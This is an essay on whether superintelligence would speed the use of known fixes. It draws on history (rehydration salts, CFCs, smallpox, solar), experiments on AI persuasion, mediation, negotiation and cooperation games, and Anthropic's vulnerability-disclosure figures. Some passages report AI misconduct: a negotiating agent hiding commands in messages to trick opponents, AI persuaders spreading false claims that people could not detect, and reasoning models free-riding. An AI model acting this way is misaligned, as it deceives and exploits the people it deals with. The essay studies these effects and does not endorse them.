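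In an Indian experiment published in 2024, Zachary Wagner and colleagues tested several explanations for why health providers often don't give oral rehydration salts for diarrhoea. They sent actors posing as parents to more than 2,000 private providers. When the actor said they preferred the salts, providers were 27 percentage points more likely to give them. Ensuring the salts were in stock added 7 points, and removing the provider's profit from selling other drugs made no difference on average. Many providers knew the right treatment but wrongly assumed that parents didn't want it. The salts prevent dehydration without stopping the diarrhoea, so a parent may not see them working. Use of the treatment spread much further in Bangladesh than in most countries after the charity BRAC taught about 12 million households to mix the drink in the 1980s and paid its teachers according to what the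 mothers remembered. An AI adviser on a phone could, at very little cost, tell parents what to ask for.

Repairing the ozone layer required countries to act together. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in aerosols and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. Thirteen years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. Governments soon tightened the treaty to require a complete phase-out, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

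Substitutes made the treaty much easier to accept, especially for DuPont, the largest producer, which expected to sell them. But the treaty also helped create the substitutes. DuPont had cut back its research in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and said in 1986 that it could supply substitutes in about five years if regulation gave it a market. The substitutes it had in mind cost more than CFCs. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer countries' costs of switching. If a superintelligence had found substitutes cheaper than CFCs, countries would have needed little of this pressure or aid.

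Smallpox took the longest. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Most rich countries had eliminated it by the middle of the twentieth century, but in the tropics liquid vaccine spoiled within days. A freeze-dried version survived the heat, and a cheap forked needle allowed the same amount of vaccine to protect about four times as many people. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958, but the campaign had little money until 1967, when an expanded programme began with American and Soviet support.

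A better plan mattered as much as better equipment. In Nigeria in 1966, William Foege's team didn't have enough vaccine for everybody, so it vaccinated the people around each outbreak and found that this could stop smallpox. The campaign then needed the cooperation of far fewer people. A superintelligence might be very good at this kind of redesign. Some people still refused, though, and in the last years of the campaign in South Asia, some teams broke into houses and vaccinated people by force, as the historian Paul Greenough has documented.

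### The 17-year figure

A much-quoted estimate in medicine is that research evidence takes an average of 17 years to reach clinical practice. It comes from Balas and Boren's *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000). *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), an influential American report, repeated their finding as about 15 to 20 years.

Balas and Boren took nine procedures, including flu vaccination and mammography, and divided each one's rate of use by the number of years since its landmark trial. Use had grown by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that speed, a procedure that started from zero would take 15.6 years (50 / 3.2) to reach 50 per cent use. Most of the remaining delay comes from getting the research published.

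The average combines very different speeds of adoption. Based on the dates in the paper, use of cholesterol screening grew by about 6 percentage points a year and would reach half of patients in under nine years. Use of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks grew by about 1 point a year and would take 45 years to reach half. The calculation also assumes that use grows in a straight line, and it measures only the time until half of patients receive the care.

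In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research and found few that they could compare. Some measured the time from ethical approval to publication, others measured from publication to an official guideline, and only one followed research all the way into practice. Several arrived at 17 years for different stretches of the process, perhaps partly because longer delays are hard to trace in the records. Balas and Boren had added up results from separate studies, one of which gave a range of 6 to 13 years. Allowing for that range makes their total 17 to 23 years. Research Impact Canada's *17 years from research to impact* describes a later Hong Kong analysis that found an average of 14 years in health, from 11 in Chinese medicine to 19 in dentistry.

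Some delay is useful because researchers need time to check that a treatment is safe and works. Morris and colleagues mention lidocaine, a drug that doctors gave widely to heart-attack patients for 25 years without evidence that it helped. But longer delays also reduce the return on research. They report that British research on heart disease earned a yearly return of 9 per cent in better health, assuming a 17-year lag. A 10-year lag would raise the return to 13 per cent, and a 25-year lag would cut it to 6 per cent.

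Doctors' inattention is probably the easiest cause to deal with. Balas and Boren cite a combined analysis of 33 studies in which simple reminders increased preventive care by 13 per cent, ranging from 6 per cent for cervical smears to 18 per cent for flu vaccination. Software doesn't need to be intelligent to send reminders. Even with an increase of that size, most of the nine procedures would still not have reached many of the patients who needed them.

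Urgency and money have sometimes shortened the delay far more. In 2020 *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asked how a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. Britain gave the first dose of a fully tested Covid vaccine outside a trial that December, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Governments had paid for factories before the trials ended, and regulators had read the results as they came in. But Pielke points out in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* that researchers had studied the underlying technology for decades, so the eleven months cover only the last part of the work.

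### Fixes that need less persuasion

Weinberg (1966) argued in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that solving a social problem means persuading many people to behave differently, whereas President Roosevelt could start the atomic bomb project with a single decision. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, therefore looked for technological fixes, which are devices or products that remove a social problem without first changing behaviour or politics. For example, a safer car saves lives even if people go on driving badly. Similarly, a woman has to decide only once to use an intra-uterine contraceptive, but she has to remember to take the pill every day.

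His forecasts were less successful. He had little doubt that huge nuclear plants would be desalting seawater on dry coasts around the world within 10 to 20 years, and he expected the price to fall eventually below ten cents per thousand gallons, cheap enough for farming. Sixty years later, desalination is common in the Gulf and in Israel, but the plants mostly push the water through membranes and don't use nuclear power. Even the cheapest desalinated water costs somewhat more than he predicted, after adjusting for inflation. The Indian contraceptive programme that he found encouraging lost momentum within a few years, partly because women suffered bleeding and got poor follow-up care.

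Weinberg conceded that "technology will never replace social engineering". He accepted that putting a fix into use takes social action, and that fixes tend to replace one social problem with another. For example, many of the gases that later replaced CFCs were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to negotiate again to limit them. Weinberg still valued fixes because they give people more options and more time.

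The economist Richard Nelson asked in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) why a country that could put men on the Moon could not improve life in its poorest city neighbourhoods. Politics is part of the answer, but Yaqub (2015), drawing on Nelson's later work, writes that much of the difference comes from the uneven growth of knowledge. Engineers understood rockets far better than anyone understood how to cut crime. If Nelson is right, some problems we think we know how to fix are actually unsolved, and superintelligence could help with them much more than Fukuyama's water example suggests.

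Mariana Mazzucato, another economist, is more hopeful about copying the Moon programme. According to Kay (2021), in *Book Review*, she thinks governments could use its methods to solve problems such as poverty, dementia and climate change. However, the Moon programme had one customer, an enormous budget and no local residents who could object.

In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, published three rules for recognising problems that a technological fix can solve. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets them out:

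1. The technology must itself contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to the solution.
2. People must be able to judge its results by fairly clear and uncontroversial measures.
3. Research is most likely to succeed when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccines meet all three criteria. A vaccine acts mostly inside the body, so it succeeds even in a badly run health system, and researchers have been improving the same basic technique for more than two centuries. Teaching children to read depends on how each teacher applies a method, and Sarewitz and Nelson saw no method that had proved effective for long. Many reading researchers would dispute that example. By 2000, trials had found better results with systematic phonics, which teaches children how letters match sounds, so schools that didn't adopt it may have been ignoring a known fix.

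The second rule helps explain why some good remedies spread slowly, since their benefits can be hard to see. Rehydration salts save lives but don't stop the diarrhoea, and parents can't see the few IQ points a child keeps because petrol is unleaded. The third rule reflects the limits of human researchers, who seldom produce a completely new core technology on demand. A superintelligence might do so often, and then problems that fail the rules today could pass them.

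Conflicts of values are harder to avoid. Pielke quotes Sarewitz and Nelson as saying that a successful technological fix lets people keep "the diversity of values and interests" that blocks other solutions. This works when people all want the result, even if they disagree about much else. Pielke's counterexample is contraception, which some people see as a solution to unwanted pregnancy and others as encouragement to behave immorally. Fluoride in tap water is another technological fix, because it protects teeth without requiring people to change their habits, but voters in Portland rejected it.

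### Cheap panels and slow connections

A cheaper remedy can also require less agreement. In today's money, solar panels cost more than $100 per watt in the mid-1970s and less than 30 cents now. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new large solar plants became about 90 per cent cheaper between 2010 and 2023.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten similar countries burn coal. When one of them switches to solar, the climate benefit is worth $50 billion, of which each country gets $5 billion. If solar costs a country $20 billion more than coal, switching alone leaves it $15 billion worse off, although each would be $30 billion better off if all ten switched, so they need a treaty. If the extra cost falls to $4 billion, each country gains $1 billion by switching alone, whatever the others do. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hidden Risks of Energy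 Innovation* describes the same case for concentrating on technology, which is that climate talks are about sharing a burden that disappears once clean energy is cheaper than dirty fuel.

Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, according to the energy research group Ember. Many households and factories bought them because grid power was expensive and unreliable, not because of a climate treaty. But politics helped make the panels cheap. Germany and other countries subsidised solar power when it was expensive, Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the demand, and costs fell as production grew. A superintelligence might have shortened that stage by designing cheaper panels.

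Today the panels are often a small part of the cost of installing solar power. An American household pays about $3 per watt for a rooftop system, and the panels account for only about a tenth of that. Australians pay less than half as much for a similar system, partly because it is easier to get permission to install one.

Large solar plants also have to wait for a connection to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken five years from requesting a connection to starting up, compared with less than two years for those built between 2000 and 2007. At the end of 2023 the queue held about 2,600 gigawatts of projects, roughly twice the capacity of all existing American power plants, though developers will never build many of them. Cheap panels had helped to lengthen the queue by attracting more applicants.

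A superintelligence could do the engineering studies for these connections much faster than people can, but building new power lines would still require consent from landowners and regulators. SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, was proposed about 17 years before construction started in 2023. A family that puts panels on its own roof avoids most of this process, which is one reason small systems can spread quickly in a country with a poor grid.

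### How well the past predicts superintelligence

The five remedies are not a fair sample, because people choose cases like these for their clear beginnings and endings. A list of failures would include asbestos, which Russia still mines even though British inspectors had documented its dangers by 1930. The length of each delay also depends on the starting date. The navy's delay would be 194 years instead of 48 if counted from 1601, when James Lancaster gave his crew lemon juice on a voyage. Eradicating smallpox took 13 years if counted from the expanded campaign of 1967.

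It is also hard to say how much each change contributed. Catalytic converters, blood tests and stricter regulation all worked against leaded petrol at about the same time. Historians can show that a converter needs unleaded fuel, but they can't test how long the producers would have resisted without converters.

Past growth in brainpower was gradual, and the new minds were about as able as the old ones. Opposing sides also shared in it, so oil companies hired more chemists while health departments hired more doctors. This history is a reasonable guide to what might happen if everyone could consult similar AI advisers, though those advisers would be far more capable than any chemist or doctor. It is a poor guide to a superintelligence that one government controlled or that acted for itself. Such a machine might also find solutions that elude people. Levine calls this "an empty supposition",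 and he is right that nobody can plan around a discovery before it exists, but a doctor in 1800 could have said the same about a smallpox vaccine that survives tropical heat, which was later developed.

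## Experiments on AI persuasion, mediation and cooperation

Several of the historical remedies went unused until people changed their minds or agreed to act together. To test whether AI would speed this up, researchers can now give some people an AI persuader, mediator or negotiator and give others a human one or none. AI has already beaten world-champion debaters at one skill, arguing by text with a stranger.

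### Changing people's minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people or AI models tried to persuade 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

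Fifty-six of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Change in rating (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
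| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching took another eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved so little that the gain may have been due to chance.

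The AI won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. An AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. An opponent of fluoridation could therefore use the same AI to produce dozens of claims against it, whether or not they were true.

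In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children asked people to give the charity part of a real £1 bonus. People who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than the control group, and people who talked to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21p more.

Most of these effects wore off. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision made roughly four and a half months later.

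An earlier, better-known experiment found a more lasting change. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had an AI model argue with about 2,200 Americans over a conspiracy theory that each of them believed. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, compared with people who discussed something else, and had not recovered two months later. Esther Boissin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 955 people and found that it worked about equally well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Nobody measured those beliefs after ten months, so it is hard to say whether these changes last longer than changes in opinions about policy.

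How much the fading matters depends on the remedy. A parent who has just learned about rehydration salts may need them that week, and a campaign could time its conversations for the week before a referendum. But a water system depends on people accepting higher charges year after year, so a council may have to keep persuading them.

Opponents can use AI too. In 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that a model with its safeguards removed could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as effectively as lower it. Hause Lin and colleagues found in 2025 that chatbots moved voters towards whichever candidate they argued for. In these experiments, each participant heard from an AI on only one side. In a real campaign, the same voter may hear from AIs on both sides, and two equally persuasive systems might largely cancel each other out.

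If they did, the result would depend on who reached more people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could help small campaigns compete with rich ones. The residents who want clean water, for instance, could afford to talk to every household. But rich campaigns could also buy better models. Even if everyone had the same models, the companies that make them could favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

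Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. However, the participants were paid to take part in a survey, and most of them probably had little at stake. A shop owner who would lose weeks of trade may accept every claim about clean water and still object to the roadworks, and the armed water sellers may refuse to talk.

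### Finding a statement that a group will accept

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It is meant to find a position that members of a small group can support. Each member writes an opinion on a public question. One language model drafts several group statements, and a second predicts how much each member would support each draft. Members then criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it.

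Tessler and colleagues tested the system with more than 5,000 people in Britain. More than 56 per cent preferred its statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The lead is modest, since 50 per cent would be a tie, and the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals. Group members' views also moved closer together, which didn't happen when they exchanged opinions without a mediator.

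Agreement may be the wrong aim, though. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites the objection that a system built to maximise consensus may work against free discussion, which might reasonably leave people still disagreeing. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system also looks for common ground without informing participants about the issue. A badly informed group could therefore agree on a remedy that doesn't work.

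A mediator could be useful even when a group can't agree. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that the mediator might report which points the group accepts and which it disputes, so that people can vote or bargain over the disputed ones. In a town divided over fluoride, it might find that nearly everyone wants fewer children to have bad teeth and that people disagree only about consent, which would favour a remedy such as free toothpaste.

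People's time still limits AI mediation. An AI mediator can read thousands of opinions, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to write theirs, read the drafts and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes that AI representatives do this for them. This would save a lot of time, but people may feel less bound by a compromise that their representatives reached without them.

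Taiwan has come closest to turning this kind of mediation into decisions. In 2015 a public consultation on Uber used Polis, software that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements and identifies statements with support across the groups. Participants broadly agreed that drivers should be licensed and insured, and the government put much of this into its rules the following year. Uber objected and suspended its service for two months in 2017, then returned with licensed car-hire firms as partners. In March 2024 about 450 citizens discussed fraudulent online advertisements in small groups with an automated moderator. A few months later Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify their advertisers' identities.

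These cases show that a government can act on what such a process produces, but we can't tell whether the software caused the decisions, because there was no comparison group and the government already wanted to deal with both problems. The Uber consultation also used fairly simple statistics rather than a language model, so a lack of intelligence probably wasn't the obstacle. The government's willingness to consider the result may have mattered more.

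### Making deals, or taking a bigger share of them

Even perfectly rational bargainers can miss worthwhile deals. Experiments with AI negotiators can show whether more skill leads to more deals or only gives one side a better price.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament in which 253 people from more than 50 countries each wrote instructions for an AI negotiator. The negotiators then played one another about 120,000 times. In one game, a buyer and a seller haggled over a chair, so whatever one gained the other lost. In two others, a landlord negotiated with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate, and both sides could gain by giving way on the issues they cared less about.

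Negotiators instructed to be friendly and sympathetic reached more deals, which brought more value to both sides in games where they could gain jointly. But they got a smaller share of the deals they reached. Dominant negotiators got a larger share but reduced the total. The negotiator that was best at claiming value hid commands in its messages to trick opponents into revealing what they would accept. Opponents rated it among the worst to deal with.

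The overall winner had instructions that made it prepare thoroughly before each negotiation and protect its plans from the other side. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time, ranked in the top 1 per cent for total value created and still took a large share for itself. Preparation seems to have increased joint gains. But all the entrants used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the tournament compared instructions rather than levels of intelligence.

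Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared how well a stronger and a weaker AI model traded for people. For a week in December 2025, the company let AI agents buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000. In two parallel markets, the company randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Across the markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

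Some of this advantage came at other people's expense, and they didn't notice. Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. The stakes were low and the participants were all colleagues at an AI company, but the result is a problem for Krier's proposal that personal agents bargain on everyone's behalf. A shop owner with a weaker agent might accept too little compensation for the roadworks and still be satisfied with the deal.

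A stronger model doesn't always get more for its own side. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared OpenAI models as buyers in simulated supply-chain bargaining. The advanced GPT-5.2 kept $2,059 per deal, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini kept $3,349. GPT-5.2 left more for the seller, which could make deals easier to reach, though a buyer who found out might ask for a greedier agent. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and how well it negotiated.

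Skill may also fail to carry over to new settings. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tested a negotiator that had learned by trial and error in one-to-one talks. It made far fewer deals when rival agents competed with it for the same scarce demand. An agent that had practised on one landowner at a time might struggle with twenty who were all watching one another's terms.

Much also depends on whether people let AI act or only ask for its advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three, exchanging chips whose colours were worth different amounts to different players. In one round they could ask an AI adviser for a recommendation, in another an AI coach commented on their plans, and in a third they could let an AI delegate take the turn. The same model played all three roles.

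In an earlier study, groups without AI achieved 54 per cent of the possible gain. Access to a delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, while the adviser added less than 1 and the coach less than 3. The adviser's suggestions were good, but players often changed or ignored them and made cautious offers that looked even, such as one chip for one chip. Players had only 60 seconds for each turn, and the AI took about ten of them, which left little time to consider advice.

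The delegate's benefit is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues call it significant in their summary, but after they correct for making three comparisons, chance alone would produce a result this large about one time in ten. When asked which role they would choose again, 44 per cent of players said the adviser and only 19 per cent the delegate. If the pattern holds outside the game, people may prefer to use AI in the role where it helps them least. These players may have delegated too little to AI, which is the opposite of what Fukuyama fears.

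### Paying for something that everyone shares

Economists study collective action problems with an experiment called the public goods game. Suppose four players have 100 points each and can put them into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. Each player ends up with 200 points if everyone contributes and 100 if nobody does. But a player who keeps her points while the other three contribute ends up with 250.

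In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had AI models play a single round of this game 100 times each. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

| Model family | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96% | 20% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 100% | 2% |
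| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 99% | 93% |

Keeping the points maximizes a player's own score in a single round, so o1 may have understood the game better. But over ten rounds, groups of four o1 players averaged 740 points, while groups of four GPT-4o players averaged 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less, and groups with more o1 players earned less.

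*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, each receiving 20 tokens per round. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among the group's members, so a player in a group of all seven got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. Before each round, players chose between a group with no sanctions and a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

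People who played a similar game in 2006 contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The ordinary model Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 and joined the group with sanctions only 28 per cent of the time. Other reasoning models fell in between, though two of those results came from a single run. To enforce cooperation, the ordinary models relied almost entirely on rewards, with the partial exception of GPT-4o-mini, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded.

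The researchers deliberately didn't tell the models what to aim for. When o1-mini explained its choices, it wrote about maximising its own payoff, so the experiment may have measured what goal a model assumes rather than how well it can cooperate. A reasoning model told to benefit the whole group might contribute everything. That would be of little help if agents work for separate owners, because a water seller, for example, would tell his agent to protect his own interests.

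### Newer models and better rules

Tests of newer models don't show that more reasoning consistently means less cooperation. Recent models in *CoopEval* (2026) consistently refused to cooperate in single-round games, whether or not they reasoned first. But *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found large differences between companies. Four advanced Anthropic models cooperated about 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated between 1.5 and 6.3 per cent of the time. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in comparable experiments. A model's developer explained more of the difference than its size or whether it reasoned.

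If cooperation depends mostly on training, a superintelligence wouldn't automatically be cooperative or selfish. Its developers would have a large influence on which it became, and they might have commercial reasons to make it loyal to the paying customer.

Reasoning can help when people's interests don't conflict. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested AI models on a game in which each player does best by cooperating, whatever the others do. Newer reasoning models cooperated every time, while the non-reasoning models didn't fully understand the game. Cheap solar panels put countries in a similar position, and better reasoning would help them see that they should switch to solar. When a remedy is still expensive, countries need some other way to secure cooperation.

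Contracts are one such way. In the four-player game above, contributing 100 points brings the contributor back only 50, so keeping them is worth 50 points more. If the players signed a contract that fined them 60 points for keeping their 100, even a completely selfish player would contribute. *CoopEval* found that contracts like this, and mediators to whom players could hand over their decisions, were the most effective ways to get capable models to cooperate. They became even more effective when competition favoured models with higher payoffs. Repeating the game worked much less well when players kept changing partners.

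In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the models that spent the most on punishing others also had the largest drops in contributions. Punishment may have driven contributions down, or falling contributions may have provoked more punishment. In the same tests, seven of eleven models contributed more at the end of a repeated game than at the start, whereas people usually contribute less over time. Simulations with AI players are therefore a poor guide to how a new rule would work on people.

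Small changes to the set-up can also affect how much models cooperate. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that cooperation fell faster when the instructions were in Vietnamese than in English. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), one model playing a game about trust cooperated 54 per cent of the time when it could see one past round and 10 per cent when it could see eighty. Another model, playing a public goods game, contributed essentially every time, however many past rounds it could see.

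Contracts work in these games because the software always collects the fine. Outside the laboratory, someone has to collect it, which is the difficulty for both the water authority's staff and AI developers who want to slow down together. The experiments suggest that capable AI agents would use enforceable contracts well, but they don't show how to bind a government or a rival company to one.

None of these experiments tracked whether an agreement or a change of mind led to a working public service. The most tangible results were small donations to a charity and a week of second-hand sales in one office. Even if a city persuaded its residents and agreed terms with every shop owner, it would still need money, permits and crews to work on its water pipes.

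## Software flaws found by AI, and how many get fixed

Software security is the best-measured current case of machines finding problems faster than people fix them. Outsiders can see whether the work gets done because a flaw is either repaired or not, and one AI company publishes a running count for each step from discovery to repair.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, for example to read private files. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a vulnerability privately tells the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code. The finder then keeps the flaw secret for a fixed period, traditionally 90 days, so the maintainers can release a patch before attackers learn of it.

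In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations the use of Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had withheld from wide release, to search their own software for vulnerabilities. The company also scans open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. A flaw in open-source software normally goes through six steps:

1. Candidate: the model flags something that looks like a vulnerability.
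2. Triage: an outside security firm reproduces the problem and judges whether it is real and how serious it is.
3. Report: the firm or Anthropic privately tells the maintainers.
4. Acknowledgement: the maintainers reply.
5. Patch: the maintainers write, test and release a fix.
6. Installation: everyone who runs the program updates it.

Anthropic's public dashboard covers the first five steps. Alan Coopersmith (2026) copied its figures for 22 May to a public mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November.

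| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received reports of about 21 flaws a day and patched about three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to patch the flaws they already know about, even if no more were reported.

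The queue before the reporting stage is even longer. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), dated 8 October, gives just over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. Within a month, the models had added nearly 9,000 candidates, while the firms had reviewed a few hundred more.

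### How far to trust the count

Maintainers had received many of the flaws too recently to have patched them by November. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but such averages normally leave out unpatched flaws. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic has to look for those fixes itself.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Some of these reports will be false alarms. Anthropic also changed how it counts, and its *About this dashboard* (2026) says the November totals leave out many reports that turned out to be duplicates. If the May total included such duplicates, removing them explains part of the rise from 6.1 to 12.4 per cent. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these figures because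 it sells the product they describe.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) found it weird that almost none of the flaws had been patched and suspected "something fishy about the data". He objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. An earlier essay on his blog, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, had asked how many false alarms the model raises before anyone filters its output. The dashboard gives only part of the answer. Reviewers confirmed 94 per cent of the candidates they checked, but they prioritised those that looked serious, and nobody has checked the other 31,000 or so.

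Anthropic also publishes a ledger with an entry for each flaw that it has reported or plans to report, and reveals the details later. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ledger with the dashboard for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. In September the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger showed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

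Garrity repeated the audit in November and found 217 fixes in the ledger, against the dashboard's 629, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic's policy of withholding details for 45 days after a patch can't explain the whole gap, because the 421 fixes claimed in September were older than that by November. Either the ledger is out of date or the dashboard includes fixes that the ledger doesn't. By the ledger's count, maintainers have patched about 4 per cent of the reported flaws, and that share hasn't improved since May.

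One project has described what the reports are like to receive. curl, a program for transferring data that billions of devices use, asked to join Anthropic's new scanning service. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, recounts that 45 claimed vulnerabilities arrived in one email on 5 November. The maintainers accepted five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't even bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg still thinks the reports are of high quality, but far too eager to call a bug a vulnerability. (curl had recently raised its own bar for what counts as one.)

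If the 3,225 unreviewed reports were right as often as those about curl, only about 360 of them would be vulnerabilities, and the total number of vulnerabilities reported would be closer to 2,200 than 5,087. People have examined curl's code closely for decades, so it is probably not typical. But a sensible maintainer would surely leave some of the 4,458 unpatched flaws until later, and that would not count as failing to use a known fix.

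### When the owner does the fixing

Organisations fixed flaws much faster in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Anthropic's *Claude Security*, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks, or about 100 a day. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

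We can't tell what share of flaws these totals represent, because nobody has published how many the same companies found and didn't fix. An "issue" may also be much smaller than a vulnerability. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those the partners had fixed. Still, differences in counting probably don't explain all of the gap between 100 repairs a day and three.

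Anthropic attributes the difference to who owns the code. A company repairs its own code, while an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer and go through coordinated disclosure. Firefox helps narrow down the cause because its code is also open, but unlike most open-source projects, Mozilla has paid engineers and controls when releases go out.

Flaws reported by outsiders can also be fixed quickly. Before Glasswing, Anthropic had begun sending Mozilla flaws it had checked by hand, and Mozilla asked it to send all of them in bulk, unchecked. Mozilla received 112 reports and fixed most of them in its next suitable release. curl, whose founder works on it full-time, had dealt with 30 of its 41 real problems within weeks of that email. Paid time and the authority to release fixes therefore seem to matter more than who finds the flaw, although both projects had also asked for the reports,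 which suggests they had the capacity to handle them.

Many projects can't handle more vulnerability reports. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. They were also getting large numbers of worthless AI-written reports from other people, and someone has to read each report to find out whether it is any good. *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the curl project would handle no vulnerability reports during July.

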